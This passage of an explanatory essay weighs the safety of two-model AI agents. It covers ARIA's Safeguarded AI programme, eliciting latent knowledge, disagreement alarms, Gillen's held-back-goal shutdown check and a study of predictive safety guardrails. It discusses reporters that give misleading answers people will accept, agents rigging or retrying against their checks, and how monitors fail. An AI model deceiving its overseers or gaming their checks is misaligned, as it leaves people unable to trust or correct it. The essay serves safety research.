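Dalrymple led a programme on this idea at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme was originally meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

That plan has changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped funding specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected most of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took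 over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The method suits cybersecurity better than a living room with a person in it, because engineers build the computer systems and can write down nearly everything that matters about them. There is evidence that it works in cybersecurity, and Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

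Ammann also observes that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which in a two-model agent are U and O0. Even a flawless proof that the room will be warm would not rule out the blocked flue.

### Does the readable answer come from the predictive model?

Without a verifier, people depend on whatever link the agent has between its models. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) studies how to train an AI to report what its predictive model contains, including facts that cameras don't capture. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is the same problem as finding φ.

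In the vault example, after the agent has held a match to the thermometer in a cold room, the direct translator reports that the room is cold, as it is in O1, while the human simulator reports that it is warm, as a person would infer from the reading. This is dangerous because both reports use familiar words, so nobody can tell from the wording which reporter produced them.

Training may not distinguish the two reporters either. If people grade every answer correctly, the reporters score the same, and the result depends on which is easier to learn. Mistaken grades favour the human simulator. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers and a misleading thermometer has fooled them in 10 cases. The human simulator gets full marks, while the direct translator loses 10 marks because people grade its correct answers as wrong.

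A two-model agent may be especially prone to learning the human simulator instead of the direct translator. The simulator needs a working copy of the human's model, and this agent already has O0 in memory. The direct translator has to interpret O1, which keeps getting stranger. Keeping O0 could therefore make misleading reports easier to produce, though this is an inference from the design that nobody has tested.

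Studying O1 until people understand it may not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center worries that training can build kinds of understanding that human-style scientific inquiry couldn't reach with similar computing power. It offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator, and its *ELK prize results* describes how some proposals fail. One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictive model's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers. If a warm reading means a 91% chance of a warm room in O0, the reporter says "warm" about 91 times in 100 and "faulty thermometer" the other 9. Its answers vary and depend on O1, but they carry no information about the room.

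A small experiment from August 2026 is more encouraging. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing ranged from half to one and a half times the reward for correctly objecting, and a label in each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a label it had never seen in training. It approved wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels, so the extra text alone didn't explain the improvement.

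In three of the nine training runs, the model never learned to use the labels. In a second experiment, a model trained on slanted political writing scored 49.8% for even-handedness without the method and 64.8% with it, but the same model scored 82.0% with no training on that writing. The bigger limitation for a two-model agent is that Harris and colleagues could write the label because they knew how their evaluator was wrong, and designers who don't know what is missing from O0 can't do the same.

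### Disagreement as an alarm

If an agent forecasts the same action in both models, it can raise an alarm when the results differ. Here is how that might work in the living room, with invented probabilities:

| Action | Chance of a warm room in O0 | Chance in O1, translated by φ | Harm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the radiator | 0.90 | 0.90 | None | No |
| Burn the furniture | 0 | 0.99 | Lost furniture | Yes |
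| Seal a hidden draught | 0 | 0.95 | None | Yes |
| Light the gas fire | 0.90 | 0.90 | Poisoning | No |

The alarm detects the burning furniture, misses the poisoning, and goes off over a harmless repair. It should also compare the models' sensor forecasts, because both models predict that holding a match to the thermometer will leave the room cold, but only O1 predicts a warm reading.

Adjusting the threshold won't remove the false alarm about the draught. O1 is worth having because it is right where O0 is wrong, so the agent's best plans will tend to set off the alarm. If the agent drops every plan that does so, it will be acting on O0's forecasts again. If people get used to overruling the alarm, they will eventually overrule it when it is correct, as it is about the furniture.

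Jeremy Gillen's proposal, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), checks the plan against a held-back part of the goal instead of a second forecast. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers test a model on data they kept out of its training. Designers would describe what they want in many overlapping ways, let the agent plan with some of the descriptions, and use the rest to check the plan. An agent asked for coffee might plan for a hot cup on the user's desk in five minutes. The held-back conditions might include no loud noises, normal use of gas and water, and the same number of people in the house. If the plan meets these conditions even though the agent didn't plan with them, it is probably not exploiting a loophole.

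Gillen's approach can catch some harms that O0 has no term for, because those harms often have effects that O0 can express. O0 may not contain carbon monoxide, but if it contains the owner, a held-back condition could be that the owner gets up the next morning. O1 forecasts that the owner won't get up, φ translates the forecast, and the plan fails the condition.

An agent that knows about the check may treat it as an obstacle. Gillen proposes making the goal conditional, so that the agent pursues g if g is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. To find out whether g is correctly specified, the agent works out what plan it would make if it wanted only g and knew of no check, then compares this plan with the held-back conditions. It has to treat the result as a fact it can discover but not influence, like something in the past. In case this fails, Gillen would give shutdown the higher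 utility, so that an agent that rigs the check will do so in order to shut down.

Byrnes objected that there is no principled distinction between exploiting a loophole and finding a clever, unexpected solution, and that people choose the label based on whether they like the result. A system that blocks loopholes will therefore block clever solutions too, a drawback that may be worth accepting. Gillen replied that a loophole is distinct because it exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one. If the held-back conditions include only things people actually want, a good plan loses nothing by meeting them.

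Byrnes and Gillen came close to agreeing. Byrnes accepted that redundant requirements are good conservative design, and that holding some back is even better if a failure leads someone to find out what went wrong. He objected only to conditions that describe how people expect the job to be done, and Gillen conceded that the post might have had too many of them. One of the coffee conditions was that the agent use the kettle in the kitchen, whereas quiet is something the user actually wants. This suggests that the alarm in the table should test for effects people care about, not for surprise.

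Another commenter doubted that the agent would leave the test alone, because an agent that prefers a successful plan to shutdown has a reason to make the plan pass. Gillen compared the agent to a patient who doesn't tamper with a medical test because they need the true result. The commenter replied that the patient needs the result because they want to be healthy, and that nobody can assume the agent wants what people want. Gillen argued that the conditional goal makes the true result useful to the agent. That holds only if the agent's world model treats the result as something the agent can't influence, which Gillen admits could be very difficult to specify.

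How the agent responds to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Suppose all of the agent's highest-scoring plans exploit errors in φ, and the check catches 90% of such plans. If the agent shuts down at the first failure, there is a 10% chance that it carries out a bad plan. If it instead tries the next plan after each failure, that chance reaches 65% within 10 attempts and keeps rising with further attempts. Gillen gives a similar warning about designers who keep reworking the goal until it passes.

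The proposal assumes that designers can state conditions in the terms of the agent's world model, but a two-model agent relies on φ for that. It also sets aside what happens when the world model changes. If the held-back conditions pass through the same φ as the rest of the goal, one error in φ can make both fail.

### Do a second model's forecasts improve decisions?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a related arrangement in which a world model forecast the safety consequences of a language-model agent's proposed actions. They compared agents that had no forecasts with agents that could consult forecasts and use them as they chose. In a third, stricter condition, a gate checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. The agents worked on digital office-style tasks and simulated household tasks.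 In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster.

| Agent | Digital safety score: no forecast | Optional | Gate | Household safe success: no forecast | Optional | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
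| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted one changed their action about 90% of the time, but only 0% to 20% of the changes that Zhao and colleagues assessed were safer. The gate did better, raising the digital safety score of all four agents by 3 to 10 points. But it lowered GLM's task-completion score by 8 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's by 5, and it used about six times as much text processing. On the household tasks, the gate raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one agent.

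The forecasts themselves were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded tasks and found that a model could be highly accurate overall and still detect risk poorly. This happens easily when danger is rare. If 50 actions in 1,000 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones. The models were also much worse at forecasting risk further into the future.

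The safety gains could persist even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts. So an agent may behave better because something made it stop and reconsider, not because it used the forecast's contents. Agents also broke safety rules after receiving forecasts that the researchers had verified for individual actions. Even when an agent makes a good decision, the readable forecast that accompanies it may not be the reason for that decision.

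The study's results concern whether a forecast affects a decision, and they favour using the forecast as a gate rather than as advice. They can't show whether a frozen O0 provides a good standard for judging what the forecast describes, because the study didn't test a two-model agent. Its extra model supplied predictions, which is not the role of O0. The agent and the forecaster usually shared the same underlying network, so there was no outdated ontology and nothing like φ between them. The safety rules were also available in ordinary language.

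### Conditions that decide the matter

Whether a two-model agent is safer than the alternatives depends on how its designers handle the following:

| Condition | Favours safety | Favours failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of φ | It is accurate in the unusual states that plans can reach, and people can check it against independent evidence | It is accurate only on average, and the planner and the reviewers both rely on it |
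| Strength of search | The agent compares few plans, or stops at one that meets a limited specification | The agent compares a vast number of plans and takes the top scorer |
| Response to disagreement | The agent stops or hands over to a backup, and people look for the cause | The agent tries new plans until one passes, or people overrule the alarm by habit |
| Who may revise O0 | People can add newly discovered harms, and the agent can't influence the process | Nobody can revise it, or the agent can |
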